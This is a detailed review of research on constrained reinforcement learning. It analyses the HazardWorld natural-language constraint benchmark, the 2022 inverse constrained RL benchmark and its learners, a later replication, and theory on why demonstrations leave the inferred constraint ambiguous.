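Yang and colleagues train the interpreter first. An agent that moves at random makes 5,000 trips of 200 steps through the grid, each with a training sentence. For every view along the way, the researchers calculate the correct mask from the true constraint and use it as a label. With y for the correct value of a square (0 or 1) and ŷ for the predicted probability, the interpreter learns to minimise

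−(1/49) × the sum of [y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)] over the 49 squares.

If a square is forbidden, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. For the budget, the interpreter minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true numbers. The 2020 experiments used a separate interpreter for each kind of rule, so no interpreter had to classify sentences as budgetary, relational or sequential.

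The policy trains next, while the interpreter stays fixed. The training algorithm, PCPO, first changes the policy slightly to increase reward, then moves to the nearest policy whose expected cost, as predicted by the interpreter, is within the budget. Yang and colleagues found that training the interpreter and policy together risks optimising the policy against masks that are still wrong.

The policy then trains again with the new rewards and the test sentences, without any penalty from the true cost function. The interpreter does not train again, so the test sentences are completely new to it, but the policy trains on the interpreter's translations of them.

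The two versions of the paper describe the policy stage differently. In the October 2020 version, the agent gets penalty costs by interacting with the environment, and the formula for the budget mask also uses the true cost. According to the NeurIPS 2021 version, this stage doesn't use the true cost. The most detailed published numbers come from the 2020 version, so they are probably for an agent that could learn safe behavior from the cost signal as well as from the written constraint.

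The random trips also break rules. In the 2020 tests of budgetary rules with a budget of zero, an agent moving at random broke the rule 17.8 times per trip. At that rate, 5,000 trips would produce roughly 89,000 violations before the policy takes its first step. Yang and colleagues include these trips in their later plots of violations during training. The trips amount to a million steps, compared with 25 million for the policy.

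### What the agents scored

For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained a fusion network with about as many parameters but no masks or predicted budget. It processes the sentence and the view separately, joins the results and chooses an action. They trained it with PCPO, and also with TRPO, an algorithm that maximises reward and ignores constraints. In 2020 they also tested POLCO's own policy network with TRPO, and with a fixed penalty of 1 per violation subtracted from the reward.

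The following 2020 results are for new sentences, the original rewards and a budget of zero.

| Agent | Budgetary: reward | Budgetary: excess cost | Relational: reward | Relational: excess cost | Sequential: reward | Sequential: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 1.2 | 17.8 | 0.9 | 19.1 | 1.1 | 9.8 |
| Fusion network, constraints ignored | 3.6 | 12.1 | 2.2 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
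| Fusion network, PCPO | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| POLCO's network, constraints ignored | 5.7 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 17.3 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| POLCO's network, fixed penalty | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| POLCO | 5.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 1.0 |

On budgetary rules, POLCO earned 5.0 of a possible 6 points and stepped on the forbidden material 1.9 times. The same network without constraints earned 0.7 points more but had four times as many violations. The reduction in violations was worth the lost points, but POLCO still broke the rules, since the budget of zero allowed no steps on the forbidden material.

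The agent trained with the fixed penalty barely moved, as Ray and colleagues had warned it might. This result supports the criticism of Prakash and colleagues' design, but the experiment did not test their checker.

POLCO never broke a relational rule, but it earned only 1.1 points, barely more than the 0.9 of an agent moving at random. Keeping a distance from scattered hazards may leave little room to reach anything, in which case 1.1 could be close to the best possible score. Or the interpreter may have marked too many squares. Finding out which is true would require testing an agent with the correct relational mask, but the published tests with correct masks cover only budgetary rules.

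In the sequential columns, the fusion network that ignored constraints did nothing, while the one trained to respect them broke the rule 11.3 times. The pattern is reversed in the other columns. Two swapped rows would explain the discrepancy, but Yang and colleagues don't comment on it.

The headline claims also changed. The 2020 claim was six to seven times the reward and 76% fewer violations on average. The 2021 claim, with the new rewards at test time, was up to 11 times the reward and up to 44% fewer violations (a factor of 1.8). The safety advantage could be smaller because the test was harder, because policy training no longer used the true cost, or because the comparisons were chosen differently. The published results don't separate these explanations.

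The factor of 11 can mislead because it depends on how little the other agent earned. In the 2020 results for budgetary rules, POLCO earned about ten times as much as the fusion network trained with PCPO, but only because that network earned 0.5 points out of 6. POLCO earned 1.4 times as much as the fusion network that ignored constraints.

For the robot, Yang and colleagues report more reward with fewer violations "in most cases". An agent choosing random actions also had few violations, because random forces on the controls hardly move the robot. On budgetary rules with a budget of zero, a fusion network that ignored the rule earned the most reward and broke the rule very often.

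In another test, the grid agent received several sentences at once after training with one at a time. POLCO added up the masks for the individual sentences, without further training, and did better than the comparison agents on both reward and violations. This is an advantage of having an explicit map, but the addition is part of the program, so the agent didn't have to learn how rules combine.

None of these results has error bars. Reinforcement learning training can vary a lot between random seeds, so small differences between agents may be due to chance. The gap between POLCO and an agent that ignores constraints is too large for this to be a concern, but some differences in the tests of individual components are much smaller.

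### An agent that reads perfectly

Yang and colleagues removed each component in turn to find out what it contributes. They used budgetary rules and replaced the interpreter's predictions with the true mask and budget, so that its errors could not affect the outcome.

| Agent with correct mask and budget | Reward, budget 0 | Cost minus budget, budget 0 | Cost minus budget, budget 2 | Cost minus budget, budget 4 |
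|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything included | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Without the constraint mask | 3.9 | 2.5 | 0.8 | −1.8 |
| Without the budget mask | 5.2 | 2.3 | 0.2 | −1.6 |
| Without the extra budget input | 4.5 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −1.2 |

Negative numbers correspond to an excess cost of zero.

Without the constraint mask, the excess cost at a budget of zero rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the 66.67% increase that both versions of the paper report. At a budget of 4, the agent without the mask stays within the limit and has a lower cost than the complete agent.

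The budget mask explains most of this pattern. Yang and colleagues note that it is a scaled copy of the constraint mask, because each forbidden square holds the cost so far minus the budget. At a budget of 4, an agent that hasn't broken the rule sees −4 on every forbidden square and can do without the constraint mask. At a budget of zero, it sees 0 on both forbidden and safe squares until its first violation. The 66.67% therefore measures what happens when the constraint mask is removed and the budget mask starts out blank. Over all budgets, the complete agent earns 5.12% more reward and commits 2.22% fewer violations than the next-best variant on each measure, which is weak evidence without error bars.

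In the first row of the table, where the budget is zero, an agent given the correct mask and budget still stepped on forbidden squares 1.5 times per trip. An agent using the interpreter's predictions did so 1.9 times. Taken at face value, these figures mean that misreading accounts for only 0.4 of the 1.9 violations, and the other 1.5 would have occurred even if the agent had understood every sentence perfectly. Researchers who want to know how well the agent reads therefore have to examine the interpreter directly.

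### How much reading the sentences require

Yang and colleagues did examine it in 2020. They compared the interpreter with a rule that counts words. For each material, the rule multiplies how common the material is in training by how often each word of the sentence occurs with it:

P(lava | sentence) ∝ P(lava) × P(word 1 | lava) × P(word 2 | lava) × …

The rule then picks the material with the highest result. It doesn't use word order or grammar, and for most sentences it effectively checks whether the word "lava" appears.

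| Kind of rule | Interpreter, squares correct | Word counting, squares correct | Interpreter, squared error of budget | Word counting, squared error of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgetary | 96.06% | 95.86% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Relational | 81.46% | 65.49% | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Sequential | 91.84% | 91.36% | 0.0002 | 0.22 |

For budgetary rules, the two are practically equal, each getting about two of the 49 squares wrong in an average view. If a keyword is all that matters for the map, a neural network that had learned to read could do no better on these sentences, so the test can't distinguish reading from spotting a keyword. The budget is harder to predict because the sentence may express it as "once", "5 times" or "at all". The interpreter is clearly better at this, with a typical error of about 0.46, the square root of 0.21. Because the policy also receives the prediction rounded down,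 errors of that size could often change the number of visits it allows. For relational and sequential rules, the 2020 budget was always zero, so their low errors are weak evidence of reading.

The interpreter does better than word counting on relational rules, with about nine squares wrong per view compared with 17. This would fit a mask that also covers the area around each hazard, since word counting picks a material and ignores distance. Nine errors are still a lot for a policy that has to plan a path between the squares, and they may help explain its low reward.

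Sequential rules should be the best test of grammar. Swapping "water" and "grass" in "don't walk on water after walking on grass" reverses the rule without changing the word counts. Yet word counting comes within half a percentage point of the interpreter in per-square accuracy. This measure hides the difference that matters, because an agent can see dozens of ordinary squares for every one that its next step might make forbidden. Yang and colleagues show an example in which the mask is almost blank until the agent visits grass, then marks the right squares. That is better evidence of memory than the accuracy figure, though it is only one example.

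### New wording, old rules

The 2021 paper describes the training and test sets of text constraints as disjoint. The two sets share no sentences, but the underlying rules are the same, as Yang and colleagues state in their description of the test.

The sentences express few distinct rules. The prompts for budgetary rules offered three materials and budgets from 0 to 5, which makes 18 different rules. The 432 budgetary sentences therefore average 24 per rule, about 19 in the training set and five in the test set. Sequential rules have at most nine pairs of trigger and dangerous material, with an average of 32 sentences per pair. When an interpreter is tested on a new sentence such as "Four is the most number of times you can touch water", its training data probably included more than a dozen other sentences that set the same limit for water.

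HazardWorld thus measures whether an agent recognises a familiar rule in unfamiliar words, which is useful because users won't all phrase a rule the same way. But an interpreter could pass by sorting sentences into 18 categories, without learning how a number and a material combine into a rule.

A split by rule would have tested that. Suppose the training set contained every budget for lava and water but only 0 to 3 for grass, and a test rule allowed at most five steps on grass. To follow it, an agent would need to have learned the meanings of "grass" and "five" separately rather than a list of rules. A harder split would leave one of HazardWorld's three kinds of rule out of training entirely. The limits of those three kinds also matter here. *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) contrasts earlier text constraints, which concern a single state or entity, with constraints that cover a whole trajectory.

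The paper's opening example, "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", doesn't fit the sequential prompt given to workers. It describes a material that is dangerous at first and becomes safe later, whereas the prompt describes a safe material that becomes dangerous after a trigger. At least one worker seems to have written the first kind of rule anyway, since the 2020 paper quotes "Grass will surround your boots and protect you from dangerous lava" as a sequential rule. Taken literally, this means lava is safe after a visit to grass. If the worker was given the standard prompt, the true constraint makes lava dangerous after a visit to grass, and an agent that correctly followed the worker's sentence would lose points.

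In 2020, Yang and colleagues also tested agents trained on HazardWorld on a new layout, Lavawall, which contains lava but no water or grass. At a budget of zero, POLCO earned 3.7 points and stepped on lava 2.9 times, compared with 54.7 times for the same network without constraints. The agent with the fixed penalty earned 1.8 points and never touched lava. It therefore did better than POLCO on the combined score that Yang and colleagues used, reward minus excess cost, with 1.8 against 0.8. At a budget of 4, POLCO had the higher combined score, with 2.7 against 1.8, but it exceeded its limit by 1.8 steps even though it had met lava throughout training.

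### The sentences that the filter removed

The 2020 paper describes the ambiguity of language as the main difficulty in turning sentences into constraints. The benchmark contains little of this ambiguity because an undergraduate student read the workers' answers and removed those that were off topic or did not clearly describe what to avoid. Some of the removed answers were useless, such as "good" and "asdf". Another, "Just avoid the perimeter when collecting the objects, and you'll be safe", was good English but didn't express the constraint the worker was given.

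The filter makes fair scoring possible, but it also removes the cases in which an agent should notice that it doesn't know what the speaker means. In HazardWorld there is always a right answer, and the agent can't ask a question or earn credit for choosing the more cautious of two readings. Even the worker who wrote the rule about not getting too close to the television would have been given a number of steps to include.

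Some ambiguous constraints still passed the filter. "Always stay 1 step away from lava" allows the agent to stand next to lava, but "Any block within one unit of a grass cannot be touched" forbids standing next to grass. "The explosion radius of grass is three, so stay at least that distance away" doesn't make clear whether a distance of exactly three is safe, since an explosion with that radius would reach it. HazardWorld resolves these cases using the number in the worker's prompt. An agent that reads a constraint differently incurs a violation or takes an unnecessary detour, even if most people would read it as the agent did.

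### Where the labels come from

In the 2021 version, POLCO's policy trains without the true cost, but its interpreter trains on masks calculated from the true constraint. *Free-form Natural Language Constraints*, the 2024 paper that criticised Prakash and colleagues for needing the true cost, describes POLCO as not needing it, which is correct only for the policy.

These labels give much more information than a cost signal, which covers only the step just taken. They cover all 49 squares in view at every step, including squares the agent never visits, and the true budget comes with them. Over a million random steps, that is up to 49 million labelled squares. The fusion network gets none of these labels and has to learn to read from the consequences of its own actions. POLCO may therefore outperform it because of the split into interpreter and policy, the labels, or both. Yang and colleagues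 did not run a comparison that would separate these explanations, such as training a fusion network on the same labels.

A simulator can generate the labels automatically because the lava's location and each sentence's meaning are already in its code. Outside a simulator, someone would have to go through recordings and mark every forbidden spot for every sentence, which is more work than writing the cost function that the sentence was supposed to replace. That effort is worthwhile only if the interpreter can then handle many more rules than the labels covered, which the 80/20 split does not test. Yang and colleagues suggest training the interpreter without explicit labels as future work, and later researchers have pursued this with pre-trained language models, testing their methods on HazardWorld.

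## The first shared benchmark for inferring constraints, 2022 to 2023

Researchers had a benchmark for constraints stated in natural language, HazardWorld, by 2020. The first shared benchmark for inferring constraints from demonstrations came in 2022, when Liu and colleagues released the one they presented the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It consists of five simulated robots, a highway simulator and a set of small grids. Every task comes with expert demonstrations, and the package includes code for four learning methods, so researchers can compare a new method with these four on the same data.

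Nobody knows which constraints real drivers obey, so Liu and colleagues wrote their own into each simulator to score the learning algorithms. As a result, the benchmark tests simpler rules than the ones drivers follow.

| Task | Inputs | Controls | True constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked Half-Cheetah | 18 | 6 | position x ≥ −3 |
| Blocked Ant | 113 | 8 | position x ≥ −3 |
| Biased Pendulum | 4 | 1 | position x ≥ −0.015 |
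| Blocked Walker | 18 | 6 | position x ≥ −3 |
| Blocked Swimmer | 10 | 2 | position x ≤ 0.5 |
| Highway, speed | 76 | 2 | speed ≤ 40 m/s |
| Highway, distance | 76 | 2 | distance to other cars ≥ 20 m |

### A constraint has to cost something

The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Half-Cheetah and Ant have the same forbidden zone as in Anwar and colleagues' experiments. Walker is another two-legged robot, and Swimmer is a chain of three segments. All four earn reward for covering distance, whichever way they go. Liu and colleagues put the forbidden zone on the side where the robot moves more easily, which is behind Half-Cheetah, Ant and Walker and in front of Swimmer.

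They chose the thresholds by experiment. For each task, they trained one agent with plain PPO, which ignores the constraint, and another with PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true cost. A threshold was suitable if the first agent often broke the constraint to earn more reward and the second obeyed it and earned less. Without this gap, the task would be useless because an agent that never used the demonstrations could get a perfect score by maximising reward.

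In the pendulum task, a cart balances a pole for up to 100 steps. Each step earns 0.1 when the cart is at zero or to the right of it, and 1 when the cart is at −0.01 or further left. The forbidden zone starts at −0.015 and extends left. An agent that knows the rule exactly can therefore stop in the 0.005-wide band between −0.015 and −0.01 and collect the full reward without breaking the rule.

### A highway with a tuned speed limit

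The highway task uses HighD, a dataset of traffic that drones recorded on German highways. Liu and colleagues cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. At the start of each episode, the simulator picks a scenario at random and gives the agent control of one car, while the other vehicles follow their recorded trajectories. The agent receives features such as its own speed and the distances to nearby vehicles. It has to reach its destination without colliding, leaving the road or running out of time.

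The designers first considered speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, which are closer to the limits in most countries. But the agent's car starts at a speed taken from the recordings, and in many scenarios this was already above 35 m/s, so the agent had broken the limit before it could act. They settled on 40 m/s (144 km/h).

The distance limit was first based on the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, which is 60 metres at the dataset's average speed of about 30 m/s. Agents trained on the true cost of a 60-metre rule often drove off the road to keep the gap, and agents also drove poorly under a 40-metre rule. The final limit is 20 metres, which suits the benchmark but is only a third of the recommended gap.

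The simulator also uses the same 20-metre minimum distance for every vehicle, at every speed and in all traffic, although Liu and colleagues mention that people leave more room around trucks and slow down on crowded roads. They acknowledge that their constraints are mostly linear and list more varied ones as future work.

### The experts are trained agents

For each task, Liu and colleagues trained the expert with a cost of 1 for every step that broke the rule, then kept only its trajectories without violations. On the highway, the recorded drivers therefore contribute only the surrounding traffic and the starting speeds. This is easy to miss because Liu and colleagues introduce the task as following constraints learned from human drivers' trajectories, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which reuses it, also mentions a set of human driver trajectories. A good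 score on this task shows that a method can learn from a network penalized for every violation, but not necessarily from people, who have their own preferences about comfort and haste and sometimes break the rules they believe in.

An expert trained with a Lagrangian method may also take detours that the rule doesn't require. Liu and colleagues found that on some of the easier tasks, Lagrangian agents that received the true cost earned less reward than agents trained under an inferred constraint.

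### Four learners

Three of the benchmark's four methods are based on methods that Anwar and colleagues compared. All four use ICRL's alternating procedure, and none receives the true cost.

- Binary Classifier Constraint Learning (BC2L) trains a classifier to tell the expert's trajectories from the policy's. It treats whatever looks unlike the expert as costly and trains the policy with the Lagrangian method.
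- Generative Adversarial Constraint Learning (GACL) is the adapted version of GAIL. It also learns a number ζ between 0 and 1 for each state and action, but adds log ζ to the reward and uses no budget. A value of 0.9 takes 0.11 off the reward, a value of 0.01 takes off 4.6, and the penalty grows without limit as ζ approaches zero.
- Maximum Entropy Constraint Learning (MECL) is the method of Anwar and colleagues, which extends the likelihood approach of Scobee and Sastry to continuous states.
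- Variational Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (VICRL) is the new method that Liu and colleagues propose.

BC2L, GACL and MECL assign a single number to each state and action. A value of 0.5 may mean that the learner has plenty of mixed evidence about a place, or that it has almost none. VICRL keeps these cases apart by learning a probability distribution for φ, the degree to which an action is allowed. It uses the Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β:

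φ ~ Beta(α, β), with mean α / (α + β).

The larger α + β is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its mean. A neural network outputs two numbers for each state and action, and the function log(1 + e^f) turns each number f into a positive parameter. VICRL then samples φ from the distribution and uses 1 − φ as the cost.

The training objective is

E[log P(D | φ)] − KL(learned distribution ‖ prior),

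where D is the set of demonstrations and the average E is over the learned distribution. The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood, which always favours more constraints. The second measures how far the learned distribution has moved from a prior, a Beta distribution that the designer fixes in advance. The following table shows this penalty for an invented prior of Beta(9, 1), under which most actions are allowed.

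| Learned distribution | Mean of φ | Standard deviation | Penalty in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.8 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 4.2 |
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.1 | 0.09 | 21.7 |

The learner can declare an action almost certainly forbidden only if doing so raises the log-likelihood by more than 21.7 nats. It incurs a penalty of 0.8 nats even for becoming more confident without changing the mean, whereas the penalty in the method of Anwar and colleagues depends only on how much the network forbids. The designer still decides how heavily constraints are penalized, here by choosing the prior.

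Liu and colleagues attribute VICRL's results to how it handles uncertainty. The agent has to satisfy all the constraints it samples, and a wide distribution will sometimes produce a low φ, so the agent stays away from places it knows little about. A low violation rate may therefore come from general caution as well as from a better estimate of the rule.

### No method wins everywhere

The violation rates on the seven tasks were as follows.

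| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The feasible rewards, with the published spreads, were these.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
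|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 3,478 ± 417 | 870 ± 499 | 3,025 ± 1,365 | 3,806 ± 512 |
| Ant | 7,214 ± 993 | 11,956 ± 1,981 | 8,546 ± 1,262 | 13,670 ± 2,512 |
| Pendulum | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 5.73 ± 5.60 | 1.02 ± 1.63 | 6.64 ± 4.45 |
| Walker | 28 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 127 ± 52 | 93 ± 94 |
| Swimmer | 578 ± 148 | 142 ± 152 | 64 ± 108 | 191 ± 155 |
| Highway, speed | −19.13 ± 2.99 | −0.29 ± 11.18 | 0.97 ± 11.48 | −0.90 ± 11.80 |
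| Highway, distance | −17.02 ± 3.31 | 3.84 ± 11.28 | 2.15 ± 10.45 | 4.60 ± 11.71 |

VICRL has the highest average reward on four of the seven tasks. MECL has the highest reward on Walker and on the highway with the speed limit, and GACL has both the highest reward and the lowest violation rate on Swimmer. VICRL's violation rate ranges from 0% on Half-Cheetah to 59% on Swimmer. On the highway, its car breaks the speed limit on about one trip in four and the distance rule on almost one in three.

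On the highway, GACL has by far the lowest reward because its car leaves the road much more often than the others. It also has the fewest violations, because a car that leaves the road early has little opportunity to speed. Judged by violation rate alone, GACL would look like the safest driver. On Walker, GACL never broke the rule but earned less than a quarter of MECL's reward.

None of the methods was good at preventing collisions on the highway, especially under the distance rule. This is odd, because a car has to come within 20 metres of another to hit it, so an agent that had learned to keep its distance would also have avoided collisions.

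### How much the differences mean

On the highway with the speed limit, BC2L, MECL and VICRL have average rewards of −0.29, 0.97 and −0.90, with spreads of more than 11 points. These results don't support any ranking of the three methods, and Liu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in reward between VICRL and the other two. VICRL's advantage on the highway distance task is just as small compared with the spread. Its lead over BC2L on Half-Cheetah, 3,806 against 870, is more convincing because it is much larger than either spread.

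The published spreads for the violation rates are less informative. For the robots, they are all close to p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. For instance, MECL's 40% violation rate on Half-Cheetah has a spread of 0.24, which equals 0.4 × 0.6. If the spreads were calculated this way, they depend only on the rates and don't show how much training runs differed from one another.

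Liu and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds on the robots and three on the highway. For each seed, they ran significance tests on 100 runs of the trained agents, then averaged the p-values across seeds. With 100 runs, such a test can reliably show that two particular agents differ. It provides much less evidence that the methods would differ again if retrained, because each method was trained only five times on the robots and three times on the highway.

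A poor score can also come entirely from the policy training, even when the inferred constraint is correct. Liu and colleagues warn that the Lagrangian method is sensitive to the starting value of its multiplier and to the learning rate, so a policy trained under the exact true constraint might still not match the expert. The results on HazardWorld were ambiguous in the same way.

### A boundary the robot never approaches

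Most of the robot tasks don't test whether the learner has found the boundary. On Half-Cheetah, the best plan under the rule is to run forwards and never turn back. An agent that wrongly puts the boundary at x = −1, or at the starting point, will also run forwards and get the same violation rate and reward as one that knows the boundary is at −3. The same applies to Ant, Walker and Swimmer. A learner can do well on these tasks by finding out only which side is forbidden.

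Only the pendulum was built to reward precision, since the cart has to stop between −0.015 and −0.01 to earn the most. Even the best method there, VICRL, had a feasible reward of only 6.64 and violations in 39% of its runs. Under the published reward rule, an agent that knew only that the left side is dangerous could balance the pole to the right of zero for all 100 steps and collect 10 points without a violation. An agent that stopped in the highest-reward band could earn almost 100.

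For VICRL, Liu and colleagues also plotted the learned cost against the robot's position, which allows a direct comparison with the true boundary. They could do this because they knew which of up to 113 inputs to put on the axis. If the rule were unknown, someone would have to find the relevant input first.

### The right route with the wrong map

Liu and colleagues built 7 × 7 grids with four arrangements of forbidden squares, each with a start and a target. The grids are small enough to show the whole constraint at once. They replaced PPO with policy iteration, a planning method that works through every square in turn. This removes much of the uncertainty from policy training, so the results depend more directly on the inferred constraint.

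BC2L, MECL and VICRL learned policies that closely matched the expert's, but the maps of forbidden squares they inferred were very different from the true ones and usually larger. MECL and VICRL both include a penalty meant to prevent this, but it had little effect.

A hypothetical example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose five squares of the grid are forbidden, and the expert always walks the same 13 squares from one corner to the opposite one. A learner that forbids the other 36 squares is right about all five forbidden squares but wrong about 31 safe ones. The only route left is the expert's, so the agent reaches the target without a violation and earns the same reward as the expert. A learner that forbade only the five correct squares would get the same score.

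If the task changes so that the agent has to start from one of the other two corners, the first learner's map leaves it no permitted route, but the second learner's map lets it plan a new one.

Neither of the benchmark's main measures can detect the 31 mistakes. The violation rate counts only steps into squares that are truly forbidden, and the feasible reward drops only if a wrongly forbidden square lies on a better route. Anwar and colleagues had earlier exposed overly broad constraints by transferring them to other robots, and Scobee and Sastry had counted the false constraints on their grid. The benchmark scores each constraint on the task it was learned from, and Liu and colleagues compared the grid maps by eye. Matching the expert is therefore weak evidence that a learner has recovered the rule, including on the robot and highway tasks, which have no such map to check. Formal work from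 2023 on explains why many different constraints can fit the same demonstrations.

### Bad demonstrations, noise and two rules at once

The 2019 greedy search would drop a true constraint after a single violation in the data. To test how such violations affect the newer methods, Liu and colleagues made the experts take some random actions, until 20%, 50% or 80% of their trajectories contained violations. On Half-Cheetah, violation rates rose and feasible rewards fell as this share grew. GACL and BC2L degraded most. MECL was the most robust, although its performance fell sharply at 80%.

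Random actions are a convenient way to corrupt demonstrations but an odd model of human error. They make the expert err at random everywhere, both inside and outside the forbidden region. By contrast, a driver who always speeds on empty roads breaks the rule consistently, and a learner could easily infer that speeding there is allowed.

In another test, the researchers added random noise to the robots' movements at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a spread parameter of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The methods still worked at the two lower levels but began to fail at the highest. Moderate noise even reduced the violation rates of MECL and BC2L. Liu and colleagues explain that the noise made the inferred constraints stricter. Excessively strict constraints were also the problem on the grids, but here they improved the score.

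Finally, they combined the speed and distance rules on the highway and trained new experts to obey both. The learners broke each rule about as often as before but earned much less reward. If VICRL still broke the two rules on about 24% and 31% of its trips, it broke at least one on between 31% and 55% of them, depending on how often it broke both on the same trip.

### What an outside group found

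In 2024, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, who had no part in the benchmark, reran its five robot tasks with the original code and expert data. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they asked whether constraint inference needs the Lagrangian method.

Adjusting the multiplier λ makes sense when the cost function is fixed. In constraint inference, the cost function is learned. If it can be scaled freely, doubling it has the same effect as doubling λ, so λ is redundant. Hugessen and colleagues prove that the problem is then equivalent to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

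They then trained this simpler method for five million steps on each robot, with five seeds. Across the five tasks combined, the plain version broke the rules less often than MECL on nearly every summary statistic, and its rewards were generally higher, though not always significantly. A version with three adjustments, including a penalty for assigning cost to anything the expert did, also earned significantly more than MECL.

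Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is weakened by their use of SAC to train policies, rather than the PPO in Liu and colleagues' code. When they rebuilt MECL with SAC, it did worse than the original. The improvement may therefore be due to the missing multiplier, the training algorithm or the interaction between them. Results for all methods also varied a lot between seeds. On two of the five robots, the ranges for MECL and every version of the new method overlapped in both reward and violations.

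They also repeated the test with spoiled demonstrations on Half-Cheetah. GACL earned no feasible reward at any level, as in the original finding. But MECL's violation rate was close to zero at all three levels, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 40% with clean demonstrations on the same robot. Differences between seeds could explain this, or the random actions may have made MECL's constraint stricter, as noise did in the earlier test. Either way, a single published violation rate for one of these methods is only a rough estimate.

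Even if a simpler method obeys the rules equally well, it may learn a constraint that is less useful in other settings. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and reports a trade-off between reducing complexity and generalising. The robot tasks cannot show this trade-off because they don't test an agent's learned constraint in other settings.

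### What later researchers kept and what they changed

Other groups soon adopted the highway task. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses both of its rules and averages the results over ten seeds, up from three. The task suits the causal version of the entropy model because the traffic is unpredictable. In 2024, *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reported fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods on the same two rules.

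VICRL remains a common baseline. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) tests it on Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task and lists nine settings tried for it. If researchers pick the setting with the lowest violation rate, they are using the true constraint to choose the learner, even though the learner never receives it. An engineer who had only recordings of drivers couldn't choose a setting this way.

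That engineer would also have trouble with the training procedure. All four methods in the benchmark train in the simulator while they estimate the constraint, and they break rules during this training. Liu and colleagues listed learning from recordings alone as an open problem. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (2024) proposes a method for it, on the grounds that collecting new data is often dangerous and expensive. The later survey by Liu and colleagues groups this method with VICRL, as methods for demonstrations that cover only part of the environment.

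The robot tasks have changed more than the highway. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) uses five MuJoCo tasks in which the rule may concern position, forward speed, joint speed or foot angle. In two, the rule limits forward speed and the reward increases with it, so an agent that ignores the rule soon breaks it, and an expert's restraint is easy to notice. In others, the reward doesn't include the constrained quantity, so an agent may stay within the limit or exceed it as a side effect of how it walks, which gives a learner much less evidence of the rule.

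The rules in the 2026 tasks are harder to guess than a forbidden side of the room, but they make comparisons over time difficult. For example, the 2022 benchmark required Blocked Ant to stay in front of x = −3, while the 2026 task called BlockedAnt limits the combined speed of four joints.

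## Why demonstrations do not settle the rule, 2023 to 2026

On the small grids of the 2022 benchmark, learners matched the expert while inferring very different maps of forbidden squares. A better algorithm can't fully remove this ambiguity, because different constraints can lead to exactly the same behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) works out how much ambiguity remains even with unlimited demonstrations. It studies the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the costs and budgets and infers the reward. Much of the mathematics also applies to inferring constraints, because behaviour depends on reward and cost together.

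### A limit that looks like a weaker preference

Their smallest example has one state and two actions. The first action earns a reward of 0 and the second earns 2, but the rule allows the second at most 75% of the time. The expert also receives an entropy bonus, so without the rule it would choose each action with probability proportional to e^reward and take the second 88% of the time. Under the rule, it takes the second 75% of the time.

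A learner that doesn't account for the rule would infer that the second action's reward is only 1.10 higher than the first's, because the expert chooses it three times as often and e^1.10 is about 3. A learner that does account for the rule can't recover the true reward either. Any difference of 1.10 or more fits, because the limit holds the second action's share at 75% whether it earns 2 or 200.

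In constraint inference, the learner would know the reward of 2 and look for the rule. A fixed penalty of 0.90 on the second action reproduces the expert's behaviour, although the real rule is a limit. The penalty and the limit lead to different behaviour only when the reward changes. The middle row below is the original example, and the other two extend it.

| Reward of second action | Share under the 75% limit | Share under a fixed penalty of 0.90 |
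|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 75% | 89% |

The agent that receives the penalty breaks the rule when the reward is higher, and takes an action less often than it safely could when the reward is lower.

### Refundable deposits

The general result covers any finite number of states and actions. If the entropy bonus has a weight of 1, a reward r fits the expert's policy π exactly when it has the form

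r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + [η(s) − γ E η(s′)] + ξ₁c₁(s, a) + ξ₂c₂(s, a) + …

Here s′ is the next state and c₁, c₂ and so on are the known costs. The function η can assign any number to each state. Each ξ can be any nonnegative number, but must be zero if the expert stays below that constraint's budget.

The term in square brackets, called potential shaping, gives the agent a penalty when it enters a room and an offsetting bonus when it leaves, so it doesn't change which route is best. The factor γ adjusts the bonus for discounting. The terms with ξ represent the ambiguity from the two-action example.

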